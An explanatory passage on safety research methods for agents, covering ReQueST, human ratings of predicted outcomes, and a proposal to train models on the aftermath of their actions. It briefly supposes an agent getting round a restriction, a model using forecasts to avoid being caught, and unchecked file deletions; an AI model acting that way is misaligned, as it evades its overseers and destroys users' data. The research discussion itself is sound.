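A person can also judge actions that an agent has simulated but not taken. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for this, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. ReQueST first learns from existing data to predict what actions lead to. It then uses these predictions to generate sequences of behaviour, and a person rates them, including any that end in an unsafe state. Several networks learn from the ratings to predict how the person would judge new behaviour, and the agent uses their predictions as its reward.

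ReQueST chooses imagined sequences that show behaviour the networks rate very highly or very poorly, behaviour on which their ratings differ, and behaviour unlike anything the person has rated. Very high ratings are worth checking because an agent would pursue that behaviour, and the rating might be wrong. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, the method learned to detect unsafe states before the agent acted in the environment.

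Rahtz and colleagues (2022) later used ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional world where an agent had to collect objects. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained with standard reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to avoid a danger without causing it. But the person giving feedback can judge only the outcomes the model predicts. If a model trained on safe behaviour wrongly predicts that a weak grip will hold a glass, the person sees an intact glass and approves. Robot video models made this kind of mistake until they were trained on failures that researchers had actually run, mostly in simulation.

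In ReQueST, a person judges whether the outcomes the model predicts are dangerous. A 2026 proposal aims instead to get a model to use what it already knows about consequences when it chooses actions. Training records for agents usually end when the task does. The proposal would extend them with a realistic account of what happened afterwards. For instance, if an agent got round a restriction, the record might describe how investigators found out and removed some of its permissions, or it might show that nothing much happened. The model would learn to predict these outcomes, in the hope that it would then consider them while still working on a task.

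This would fill a gap in the terminal records, where the loss of a folder may not show up until its owner looks for it days later. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal. ActObs comes closest, because it trained a model to predict what follows its own actions. But the model predicted only the next output, and ActObs didn't measure whether it became more careful. A model with other goals might use better forecasts to avoid being caught.

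Accurate forecasts could even make carelessness look reasonable. If 99 out of 100 unchecked deletions do no harm, a good forecaster will learn to predict no harm from the next one. It would still have to give enough weight to the remaining 1 percent to look inside the folder before deleting it, and training it to forecast doesn't teach it how bad it is to lose a photograph.
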